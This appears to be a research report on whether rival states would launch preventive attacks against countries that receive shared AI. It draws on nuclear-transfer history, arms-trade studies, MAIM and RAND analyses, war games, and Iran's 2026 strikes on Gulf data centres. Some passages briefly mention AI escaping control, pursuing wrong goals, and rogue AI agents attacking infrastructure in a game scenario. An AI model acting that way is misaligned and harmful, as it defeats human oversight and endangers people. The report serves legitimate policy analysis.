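Iran is also a doubtful case. The power station that Iraq bombed in the 1980s was a West German project and does not count as sensitive help. The 2025 attacks did hit enrichment plants that used technology derived from Pakistan's, but Kroenig dates the foreign help to 1984–95, so the attacks came three decades too late to interrupt a delivery. A rival used force while a supplier was still delivering in 1 of 12 cases (8%), with Iraq as the recipient. India's plans against Pakistan also overlapped with Chinese deliveries, which Kroenig dates to 1981–86.

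Even Iraq is an awkward fit, because it is on the list only for the rooms for separating plutonium that Italy supplied. The French reactor that Israel destroyed would not have put Iraq on the list, since Kroenig's definition excludes research reactors. Syria is missing from the list for a similar reason.

With only twelve cases, reclassifying one changes the estimated attack rate a lot. The twelve are not a random sample of possible transfers, but even if they were, 2 attacks in 12 would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 48%.

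The fractions are smaller when the comparison includes every country that received civilian nuclear help. Of those countries, Iraq, Iran and Syria were attacked. Including countries that others seriously considered attacking adds China, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea, India and South Africa. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack an important nuclear plant in South Africa, but did not get that help.

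Kroenig's statistical sample contains 156 countries. If all of them had received civilian help, other countries would have attacked 2% of them and attacked or considered attacking 6%. The true number of recipients must be smaller, so both figures must be somewhat higher. With 100 recipients, for illustration, the percentages would be 3% and 9%.

Counting agreements instead of countries would lower the attack rates again, because one country can sign many agreements. Keeley (2024) lists nuclear co-operation agreements individually, with their parties and dates, so such a count is possible. But it would answer a slightly different question, because it would include agreements that give anyone little reason to attack, such as treaties that let scientists visit each other's laboratories.

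| Transfers counted | Attacked | Attacked or seriously considered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive help, all 12 recipients | 17% | 50% |
| The same, only responses that followed the help | 17% | 42% |
| The same, only attacks during deliveries | 8% | |
| Civilian help, if 100 countries received it | 3% | 9% |
| Civilian help, if all 156 countries received it | 2% | 6% |

Most AI sharing looks more like the civilian agreements than like a plutonium plant. A company buying access to a model or a ministry running a joint research project is unlikely to alarm any state into starting a war. A few per cent is therefore a more sensible starting estimate than 17% for AI transfers in general. The estimate should be higher for a very large campus beside an air base, within range of a state that has already fired on the host country, but twelve cases are too few to estimate how much higher.

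### Conventional arms and conflict

The research on conventional arms covers far more transfers, but many of the studies do not measure preventive attacks separately. They count "militarised disputes", a category that ranges from threats and troop movements to war.

In a 2004 analysis that comes close to the question, Krause found that states that received more arms from major powers were more likely to start militarised disputes and also more likely to be the targets of them. He estimated the two outcomes separately and controlled for other likely causes of conflict. This account of his analysis comes from Binder (2021), *The effects of major conventional weapons imports on interstate and intrastate conflict*, a student thesis with a useful review of this research.

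The second result is the one that would worry a supplier, but the first helps explain it. Rivals that expect a better-armed neighbour to become more aggressive are right on average. *Dangerous weapons*, a dissertation on arms transfers and dependence, also finds that imports make recipients more likely to start disputes.

Krause's explanation is that, unless the supplier has signed a defence pact, the recipient knows more than its rival about how far the supplier would go to support it, so the two may misjudge each other when they bargain. A rival faces the same uncertainty when a supplier ships chips without saying whether it would defend them.

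Other results in Binder's review are weaker. Bremer found in 1992 that heavily militarised pairs of states fought more wars, but the difference was no longer significant once he controlled for other causes of war. Kiefer estimated that arms imports made war more likely to break out, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Kinsella's *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict* (1998) followed nine states in long-running Cold War rivalries. For some of them, arms shipments were associated with more hostile foreign policies, but less so when the state depended heavily on its supplier. Realistic changes in imports and dependence had a moderate combined effect, shifting the level of conflict by 5 to 25% of its average.

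That finding also applies to AI. A recipient that needs a steady supply of American chips and licences has a reason to show restraint, so its rival has a little less to fear. The benefit disappears if the rival sees the supplier as the main threat, as Iran does.

States buy weapons when they expect trouble, which makes all these studies hard to interpret. Baugh and Squires, who studied deliveries of tanks and aircraft to developing countries, found that wars were linked more closely to arms arriving at the same time than to arms accumulated earlier. This could mean that deliveries provoke wars quickly, or that governments buy weapons when they are about to go to war.

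In Binder's review, Pamp and colleagues (2018) made the most careful attempt to separate the effect of arms imports on conflict from the effect of conflict on arms imports. They estimated both effects together for civil wars and found that imports of major weapons raised the chance of war, but substantially only where the risk was already high. If the same holds between states, sharing AI would raise the risk of attack most where a serious dispute already exists, and very little elsewhere.

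### What voters would support

Experiments can separate the effect of a target's form of government from the effects of its other characteristics, which is hard to do with counts of past attacks. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, embedded experiments in opinion polls in the United States and Britain. They asked people whether they would support a military strike on a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and randomly varied whether the country was described as a democracy. The descriptions were otherwise identical, so any difference in support had to come from that detail or from chance.

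Respondents were substantially less willing to strike a democracy. They saw it as less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. Expecting a more damaging war or a failed strike was not the main reason for their reluctance, which agrees with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that leaders respond more to the threat than to what they could lose by attacking.

It is uncertain how widely this result applies. Some scholars contend that respondents tend to imagine a democracy as a mostly white country, and that racial attitudes account for much of the difference. In similar experiments in Brazil and China, United Nations approval affected support for using force more than whether the target was a democracy. Chinese respondents did not appear to distinguish between democracies and other states once researchers took UN approval into account.

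The experiments are also a poor guide to what Iran's leaders would do about a data centre in Abu Dhabi, since those leaders depend much less on public approval, and a data centre frightens people less than a bomb. They do help to explain why an American or British government might find it easier to justify bombing an autocracy's reactor than a democracy's.

### Transfers that never happened and recipients already in danger

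A supplier that expects an attack may decide not to send the technology. Suppose suppliers consider 20 transfers, 8 of which would provoke an attack, and cancel 6 of those 8 because they foresee the danger. Of the 14 that go ahead, 2 lead to attacks. A historian would report a rate of 14%, but the rate would have been 40% if all 20 had gone ahead.

Cancelled transfers are hard to find in the records, and the reasons for them are even harder to find. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help, starting in the 1960s, and both refused. Turkey made threats for two years over Russian anti-aircraft missiles that never reached Cyprus, so a list of weapons delivered to Cyprus would leave out this case.

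Secrecy also makes transfers look safer than they are, because a transfer that nobody discovers in time is recorded as one that drew no attack. Kroenig notes that French help took Israel from a small research programme to a bomb in under a decade, and that by the time American intelligence understood Israel's progress, Washington had few ways left to stop it.

The bias in the other direction comes from who receives help. In Kroenig's data, states that had received sensitive assistance were involved in a long-running rivalry in 76% of the years covered, compared with 27% for other states. This is partly because suppliers prefer to help states that share an enemy with them. From 1958, the Soviet Union gave China parts for its nuclear plants, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. If the United States had then attacked, someone simply counting attacks that followed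 transfers would have attributed the attack to the transfer, even though the danger existed before it.

Kroenig dealt with this problem when he tested whether help leads to nuclear weapons. He matched the years in which a state had received help with the most similar years for states that had not, based on wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. After matching, states were involved in a rivalry in 77% of the years in one group and 74% in the other, and the estimated effect of help was larger than before.

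A matched study of attacks would need to compare the recipients that were attacked with pairs of states that were as hostile as Israel and Iraq but had no transfer. There are two attacked recipients, or three if Syria is counted. The study also could not match states on factors that nobody recorded, such as how frightened their governments were.

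## Analyses and simulations: would rivals attack over shared AI

Analysts have argued since 2025 about how much a government should fear another country's AI, and there are no past cases to settle the question. Most of them write about the United States and China, each trying to build the most powerful systems for itself. They say little about allies who receive the technology from someone else, so applying their arguments to a data centre in Abu Dhabi is a fairly large extrapolation.

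Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

### How much power AI could shift

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, predicts a shift in power so large that rivals would use force to stop it. The paper describes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue other countries, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked all their infrastructure at once, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be safe even from that, perhaps because its AI could find every enemy submarine or shoot down every missile.

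A state racing for such a monopoly might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and endanger its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a reason to disable the project first, by corrupting a training run or, if that fails, by bombing the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that none will dare to bid for dominance as long as the threat holds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

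James Fearon, who traced preventive war to commitment problems in a 1995 article, thinks the fear is exaggerated. His essay is one of five in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, which the University of Pennsylvania commissioned with RAND. Fearon argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by anyone.

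AI could change that only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If 1,000 independent steps each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. The enemy could also make success harder by using decoys or by hiding weapons where no missile defence would detect their approach. In the bargaining models' terms, a nuclear-armed state's prospects in a war for its survival cannot fall very far, so it gains little by fighting early.

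Fearon limits this reassurance to states that have nuclear weapons. He expects AI to make armies better at taking or defending territory against opponents without such weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. His argument therefore gives China a good reason to stay calm about American AI, but it is much weaker for Iran, which has no nuclear weapons and would be frightened by "subnuclear dominance" alone.

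Iran has about 90 million people and the UAE about 11 million, a gap that in the past would have limited how strong the UAE could become. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to loosen that limit, because AI agents that run around the clock would turn capital into labour, and a country's power would come to depend on how many advanced chips it had. If they are right, a small, rich state has more to gain from imported chips than almost any other country.

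An ally would not gain military strength from shared AI quickly. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, who wrote another of the essays, assumes that armies and economies would take more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrived. Egypt was still struggling to absorb the weapons from its 1955 Czech arms deal when Israel attacked. A slow gain gives a rival time to adapt or to attack.

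### What leaders believe and what they cannot see

Mueller argues that what leaders believe and expect about AI matters more than the truth about it. A government convinced that its enemy is about to become invincible may attack even if it is mistaken.

Disbelief in powerful AI probably helps to keep the peace at present. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that politicians with no experience of superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction, and says it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and the paper argues that a state might take such a risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that teaching officials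 how powerful AI may become, though it seems sensible, could make them more willing to attack.

Governments that share AI have reasons to make large claims about it to impress investors, voters and allies, but rivals hear those claims too. Nasser's boast about his rockets in 1962 set off Israeli violence within weeks, although the rockets were nearly useless. A supplier that presents a data centre as a turning point in regional power may provoke the same reaction, even if the data centre just runs banking software.

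*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) lists three conditions under which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power war: its adversaries do not grasp what is at stake, it keeps the work secret, or its adversaries think they can win the race themselves. The last two offer little protection in the Gulf, because nobody can hide the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and Iran has little hope of building a better one. The safety of the campus therefore depends partly on Iranian leaders thinking it is not very important. They may be right, since no one has proposed building superintelligence there and giving it to the Emirati government.

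The political scientist Sarah Kreps puts the danger earlier, in the period when everyone expects transformative AI and no one can tell how far the others have got. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles, which governments could count, because it sits in data, code and private computer clusters. Kreps argues that states which cannot judge each other's abilities will assume the worst. She would prefer fast, fairly open development, with published test results and visible signs of how much compute each project uses.

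Her main historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. This is mixed evidence that uncertainty leads to preventive attacks, because neither superpower attacked the other. Uncertainty can also discourage an attack in the bargaining model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, because a government unsure how large a shift in power will be has some reason to wait. Both effects could occur at once. For example, Iran might fear the worst about what the Emirati armed forces are doing in a data hall but doubt that it will change much.

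Sharing frontier AI leaves a rival with more to guess about than a national project does, since a national project involves only one government. The rival has to judge what the supplier's best model can do, how much of it the recipient is allowed to use, and whether the supplier would enforce its own conditions in a war.

Analysts also disagree about how long this murky period will last. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. As of late 2026, his date looks much the closest of the three. By Kreps's reasoning, a short period is good news, but Brundage disagrees because he expects hurried companies to neglect safety and security, and governments to face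 one crisis after another.

### Whether sabotage would be worth it

A frightened government still has to believe an attack would work before launching one. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) responded to the MAIM proposal in March 2025, and Mazarr restates its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Both argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for starting one. If both sides took MAIM seriously anyway, each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

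Mazarr also doubts that a decisive moment will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and writes that neither side yet seemed to expect a sudden defeat. He favours mutual restraint and a more resilient AI industry over threats.

His objection about targets is much weaker for shared AI. A recipient may have only two or three large sites, while the United States has hundreds, and the sites in the Gulf are within range of ordinary missiles and drones. Intelligence is no easier to get, but a rival that risks less by attacking may accept worse intelligence. Mueller makes a related point in a footnote, that even a tiny chance of success can justify an attack when the attacker has almost nothing to lose. If destroying a project would be worth 100 to the attacker and the chance of success is 5%, the attempt is worthwhile whenever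 the attacker expects to lose less than 5 by making it. A few drones launched during an existing war might meet that condition, but missile strikes on the American mainland never would.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the MAIM argument into steps and puts a number on each. He works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and takes the case in which the United States tries to build superintelligence alone:

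| Step | Delaney's probability, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States succeeds | 70% |
| China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

His figures also imply a 42% chance that China attacks effectively, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgements. The total would fall to 15% if each step were 10 points less likely, and rise to 39% if each were 10 points more likely. The steps are also not quite independent. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

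He uses "attack" to include actions as mild as cyberattacks. His list escalates through unattributed sabotage, the killing of researchers and missile strikes to nuclear detonations high above the United States. He thinks China would start with the mildest actions and leave time to negotiate. Israel took similar early steps against the Osirak reactor, moving from sabotage to an air raid.

Iran's position differs from China's at each step. Iran has less reason to expect ruin from Emirati data centres than China has from American superintelligence, but if it did expect ruin, it would have fewer alternatives to force. Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot compete in AI by other means, and Iran is even less able to compete. One of his objections to the theory is that military strikes on civilian AI projects lie far outside accepted behaviour,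 but this is no longer true in the Gulf. Finally, Iran has little evidence that attacks make the United States back down, because Washington loosened its export controls for the UAE a few months after Iran had fired on the country.

### Burdette and Demelash on monopolies

The most direct study of the question is by two RAND researchers. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They deliberately leave the technical questions aside and assume that rapid progress continues. Four variables drive their analysis, as Clark quotes them:

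1. what sort of shift in the balance of power the state expects
2. how well the different kinds of preventive action would work
3. what they would cost
4. whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable, either as war or as extortion once the rival is stronger

The danger of a preventive attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to build AGI to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, states that are behind can expect to catch up, so they have less reason to fight.

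Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the low estimate for war but compares preventive "attacks", a wider category. The change matters for data centres because a covert cyberattack or a single drone raid can be fairly likely even when war is not.

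The result about monopolies may seem odd, since the state about to fall behind appears to have more to lose. A plausible explanation is that a state that already has AGI knows what the AGI can do, while a state that fears another state's future AGI has to act on a forecast. The state with AGI may also be better able to attack, because it can use the AGI in the attack.

The entries below apply the four variables to the Abu Dhabi campus. They are rough judgements that go well beyond what Burdette and Demelash studied.

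| Variable | Iran, the recipient's regional enemy | China, the supplier's great-power competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Slow and uncertain, but Iran has no nuclear weapons to fall back on | Small, and possibly in China's favour |
| Would an attack work? | It could destroy buildings that the supplier would probably replace | The same, and it would end any chance of using the machines |
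| Cost of attacking | Very high in peacetime, low during a war | Very high, with American troops next door |
| Does conflict look inevitable? | Nearly, after the wars of 2025 and 2026 | Less so, and Taiwan is a likelier cause than the Gulf |

On this reckoning, China has hardly any reason to attack. For Iran, the factors in the last two rows matter more than the technology. A state that already expects to fight, and has suffered most of the harm that fighting would bring, could add a data centre to its targets without believing in superintelligence.

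Burdette and others at RAND have reached similar conclusions about the risk of war in other publications. In one article, Burdette, Mueller and two other RAND researchers list preventive war as one of six ways AI could cause the next big war, though they think AI probably won't cause one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the main danger is the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. But Burdette, Mueller or both co-wrote much of this work, so the agreement should count for less than if several separate institutions had reached the same conclusion.

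### What games and scenarios can show

Unlike essays, war games put people in the role of the officials who would make the decisions. Two recent American games show that published games are still far from testing preventive attack.

In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players acted as a National Security Council committee advising the president after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. They found that they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A supplier and a recipient of shared AI would face the same problem. After an unexplained failure in a shared data centre, the two governments and at least one company would have to agree on whom to blame, and covert sabotage is attractive partly because they might not agree.

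CSIS's *Red Kraken* is a game about a Taiwan crisis in which China tries to delay American forces on their way to the island. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten kinds of target. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five were parts of the AI systems that increasingly run them. A side won a target by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent. The American team spread its defences, and the Chinese team responded by concentrating on West Coast ports. An ally that received frontier AI but only partly protected its many sites could likewise face a concentrated attack on some of them.

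Both games start too late to test whether sharing AI would provoke an attack. In one, rogue agents have already attacked, and in the other, Beijing has already chosen to move against Taiwan. A useful game would start before the decision to attack. For example, several teams could play Iran as the UAE prepares to receive American technology. Some teams would be told that the UAE was getting an AI data centre, others that it was getting online access to AI, and others that it was getting an ordinary arms sale of similar value. If the first group attacked more often, the technology would be the most likely reason. Even then, the players would be researchers and retired officials who face no real consequences for attacking.

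Formal games have no human players who could misjudge a situation, but they make every assumption explicit. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest over AGI as a series of such games, then adds dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, AI that pursues the wrong goals, and proliferation. Adding these dangers can create conditions for cooperation. Sharing could count as proliferation. If a recipient guarded a powerful model badly, terrorists could steal it, leaving both the supplier and its great-power competitor worse off.

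Scenarios help identify which assumption a conclusion depends on. For instance, they show that Hendrycks and Mazarr disagree mainly about whether AI progress will be sudden, and hardly at all about what a frightened state would do. They also raise possibilities that have not yet happened. But counting scenarios cannot establish how likely an outcome is. A RAND report describes eight scenarios for the long-run geopolitical results of AGI, but this does not mean that each has a one-in-eight chance. "Low in absolute terms" is also an expert judgement. It is consistent with the few per cent that civilian nuclear transfers suggest, but does not confirm that figure.

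### How shared AI compares with a reactor

Most of the evidence about attacks on shared technology comes from nuclear cases, so its relevance to AI depends on how closely AI resembles a reactor. That resemblance differs for each form of sharing. The comparison below is an inference and uses Osirak as the example of a reactor.

| What the supplier shares | Possible military gain | Time until it works | What a rival can see | Could a strike undo it? | Could the supplier withdraw it? |
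|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | A step towards a bomb | About six years | The building, and roughly what it can produce | Yes, if nobody rebuilds it | Partly, by withholding fuel |
| Online access | Whatever the supplier permits | Days | Almost nothing | Only by hitting the supplier's own machines or the cables | Yes, at once |
| Data centre run by the supplier | The same, with more capacity close by | About two years, in stages | The building and its power supply | For a while | The service, yes |
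| Exported chips | Computing power under the recipient's control | Months to two years | Large clusters, but not what they do | In part, until new chips arrive | No, unless they have a remote off-switch |
| Joint development | Skills | Years | Very little | Only by attacking people | No |
| Model weights | A complete copy of the model | As soon as there are chips to run it | Nothing | No, though it could destroy those chips | No |

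Judged by the size of the gain, giving an ally a reactor is more alarming to its rivals than sharing AI. One working bomb can protect a weak state from invasion, and Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to offer anything comparable. The number of chips approved for the Gulf is also still modest. The 35,000 that Washington authorised for G42 in November 2025 would fill about 2% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus, which would hold about 1.75 million at the same density. A rival's concern about the full campus is therefore about shipments that Washington has not yet approved.

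Speed is harder to compare because a data centre becomes useful in two stages, first when the machines start and later when the armed forces have learned to do something important with them. Rivals would not have to attack before the machines start to avoid fallout, so they may still have an opportunity to attack a completed data centre during the years of learning.

A data centre is as easy to see as a reactor but much harder to interpret. Governments disagreed widely about how much plutonium Osirak could make, though everyone knew what plutonium was for. Brundage doubts that outside signals alone will ever show whether computing power is being used for civilian or military work. Opinions about what that computing power could achieve range from very little to world domination. A large, visible target with unknown contents is the least reassuring combination in the table for a rival inclined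 to expect the worst.

A strike on a data centre also removes less of the recipient's capability. Customers of a destroyed data hall can rent machines elsewhere within days if any are available, and Kreps notes that people can copy or conceal code in ways they cannot with missiles. At the end of 2026, an attacker could have destroyed at most the 4% of the Abu Dhabi campus that was finished. A strike would do more harm to a recipient that depends on its own chips when chips are scarce, because replacing them could take years.

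The forms of shared AI differ most in whether the supplier can withdraw them, and for exported chips this could change. Brundage suggests that suppliers could build in a way to switch the chips off remotely if the owner broke agreed safety standards. Exported chips would then be more like a reactor that depends on French fuel, which France can withhold. This would reassure only rivals who trusted the supplier to switch the chips off.

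No form of sharing resembles Osirak on all five points. A data centre comes closest, but it offers less military power than a reactor and is easier to replace. On balance, a rival that is at peace and calculating carefully should be less inclined to bomb a data centre than a reactor.

### Sharing can lower the danger as well as raise it

Sharing most clearly raises the danger when the recipient could not have built the technology itself and has a hostile neighbour. Shared AI would make the UAE stronger than its population and industry ever could, and Iran has neither nuclear weapons nor a comparable AI industry to offset this. But if the two countries were at peace, attacking would make sense for Iran only if the UAE stood to gain substantially. In the worked example based on Benson and Smith's model, with a two-year transfer, the rival attacked only if the transfer cut what it could expect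 from a war by about a third. A data hall that banks and hospitals share with the armed forces may never have an effect that large. Most sharing is more like online access for a ministry or joint work on a government app, which almost certainly won't have such an effect.

Whether sharing ends a monopoly depends on who receives the technology. If the United States shares AGI only with its friends, more governments have it, but to China a monopoly held by a bloc looks much like one held by a single state. Sharing with China itself would leave no monopoly to preserve or prevent. Leaks would also matter because, as Delaney points out, if China could keep stealing model weights, the American lead might never grow large enough to be worth a war. Badly guarded data centres in friendly countries would make such theft easier. Lax security might therefore make a supplier's great-power competitor less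 likely to attack, though the supplier has every other reason to avoid it.

China has further reasons to leave shared data centres alone. Mueller thinks it might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn from them through espionage and then put the technology to better use. He also lists spare capacity in allied countries as one way to make an AI industry harder to disable. If American companies could continue their work in Europe, Asia or the Gulf, a strike on the United States would achieve less. But this would put the allies at some risk, because an attacker determined to stop American AI would have to consider striking them too.

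If states are likelier to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, as Burdette and Demelash find, then the leader in AI is the likelier attacker, and that could be the United States. Suppose the United States had AGI, China was catching up, and China began sharing its best systems with a client that had no nuclear weapons. Attacking China would put American cities at risk, whereas attacking the client would do so only if China treated it as an attack on itself. If the client were Iran, Israel would have its own reasons to strike, and it has already bombed Iranian facilities that grew out of imported technology.

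## Iran's strikes on American data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Before dawn the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another drone damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first use of physical weapons against the public cloud, the computing that companies rent out over the internet. People debating whether a rival would bomb shared computing power previously had no real attack to examine.

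### From the first drones to the July missiles

After the strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" drawn up by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that controls most of Iran's missiles. The list included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. At the beginning of April, the Guards threatened several of these companies again. A day later, a strike hit an Amazon site in Bahrain, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

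Iran soon threatened the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi too. A few days before a truce on 8 April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Guards published satellite images of the campus with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War*. Just Security describes a video in which the Guards threatened to attack the campus. None of these accounts reports a hit on it.

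Iran and the United States reached a fuller agreement in mid-June that lasted about three weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* traces the collapse to alleged Iranian attacks on three ships in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 July. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) leaves out the ships and begins its account with American strikes on 8 July. The following day, President Trump declared the ceasefire over.

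On 21 July the Guards announced that they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Bahrain said its air defences had intercepted the attack, and Amazon did not comment, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). Satellite images later supported at least part of Iran's account. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes damage to two Amazon sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. On 24 July Iran hit Zallaq again to destroy what the Guards called "the remnants", according to METIS's *UAV event in Bahrain on Fri 24th July 2026* (2026).

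### What the strikes put out of action

The March strikes caused structural damage to the data centres and cut their power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Banking, payment and delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, still called the disruption localised and limited compared with earlier software faults at Amazon, which had interrupted services worldwide.

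Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another. If one zone floods or loses power, the others can take over. This works well against accidents, which seldom happen in several zones at once, but an enemy with enough drones can hit them all in the same week. Damage in several zones took the whole Bahrain region offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

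On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Markovic (2026) reports permanent losses in both Bahrain and the Emirates in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Most customers had already moved elsewhere by using backups or copying whatever they could still reach. Responsible Statecraft notes, however, that Gulf laws require governments to keep sensitive public data inside the country, so officials could not legally follow Amazon's advice to move it abroad.

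Amazon said in the same announcement that it was replacing the damaged equipment and would give an update "in the coming months". More than six months after the first drone strikes, the sites were still mostly offline.

Most of the Gulf's data centres escaped damage. At least four sites are confirmed damaged, all Amazon's, although Google, Microsoft, Oracle and others also run or rent data centres in the region. The Guards' longer list had 29 targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*.

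Very little of Iran's fire hit data centres, also. Figures in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) show that Iran had launched 7,409 missiles and drones by 6 May and that 403 got through. If the three data centres damaged on 1 March and the one hit in April were each struck by one drone or missile, they account for about 1% of those 403. If Iran had considered the Gulf's computing power a grave danger, it would presumably have fired more at the data centres.

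### The reasons Iran gave

Iran has explained most of these attacks, but its explanations vary. The first explanation in the table comes from a statement quoted in Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The April and July claims of retaliation appear in Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* and w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). OODA Loop reports the last explanation.

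| When | Amazon target | Reason Iran gave |
|---|---|---|
| March | Bahrain | To find out what part such centres play in the enemy's military and intelligence work |
| April | Bahrain | Retaliation for assassinations |
| 21 July | Bahrain | Retaliation for an American strike on the Darkhovin nuclear power station, which is under construction |
| Late July | Zallaq and Askar, Bahrain | Amazon's support for American military operations |

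None of these reasons concerns what the Gulf states might do with AI in future. That is only modest evidence against the strikes being preventive, because governments give the reasons that suit them. Iran, for example, gave two different reasons for its July attacks within about a week.

The March explanation is particularly doubtful. Iran said it had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site, but that was the one its drone had missed. According to Particle's *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Claims Strike on Amazon Cloud Site in Bahrain*, the Guards in April called their latest strike their first action against such companies, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate attack on Amazon a month earlier. Perhaps Iran aimed the first Bahrain drone at something else and came up with the reason afterwards.

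The hits in the UAE are harder to explain as accidents. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran aimed at the data centres there, since its strikes elsewhere in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a Shahed drone can easily hit a target that big.

RUSI adds that a junior commander may have picked the targets, and says this is largely irrelevant to the strategic considerations. But it matters a good deal for the question of preventive war, because an officer choosing among American assets on the first night of a war was probably not thinking about how strong the UAE would be in 2030.

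### Retaliation and pressure

Just Security gives the simplest explanation, that Iran was retaliating and wanted to push Washington towards a ceasefire. The timing of the strikes in both March and July fits this explanation. Aaj TV's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on 21 July the Guards also claimed attacks on American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, so Amazon was one of several American targets.

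The April statement is the best evidence for this reading. The Guards said they had warned that they would target American technology companies if the assassinations continued, which implied that the companies would be safe if the killings stopped. A state trying to prevent a future shift in power would gain nothing from such a bargain, because the data centres would keep growing even after the killings stopped.

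The United States, rather than Iran, may have carried out a preventive attack in the July exchange. Darkhovin is an unfinished nuclear plant, so if the United States bombed it, that strike resembles Israel's raid on Osirak more closely than Iran's reply does. But *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) quotes the American military as saying that its strikes were meant to weaken Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping. That aim does not obviously explain bombing a power station.

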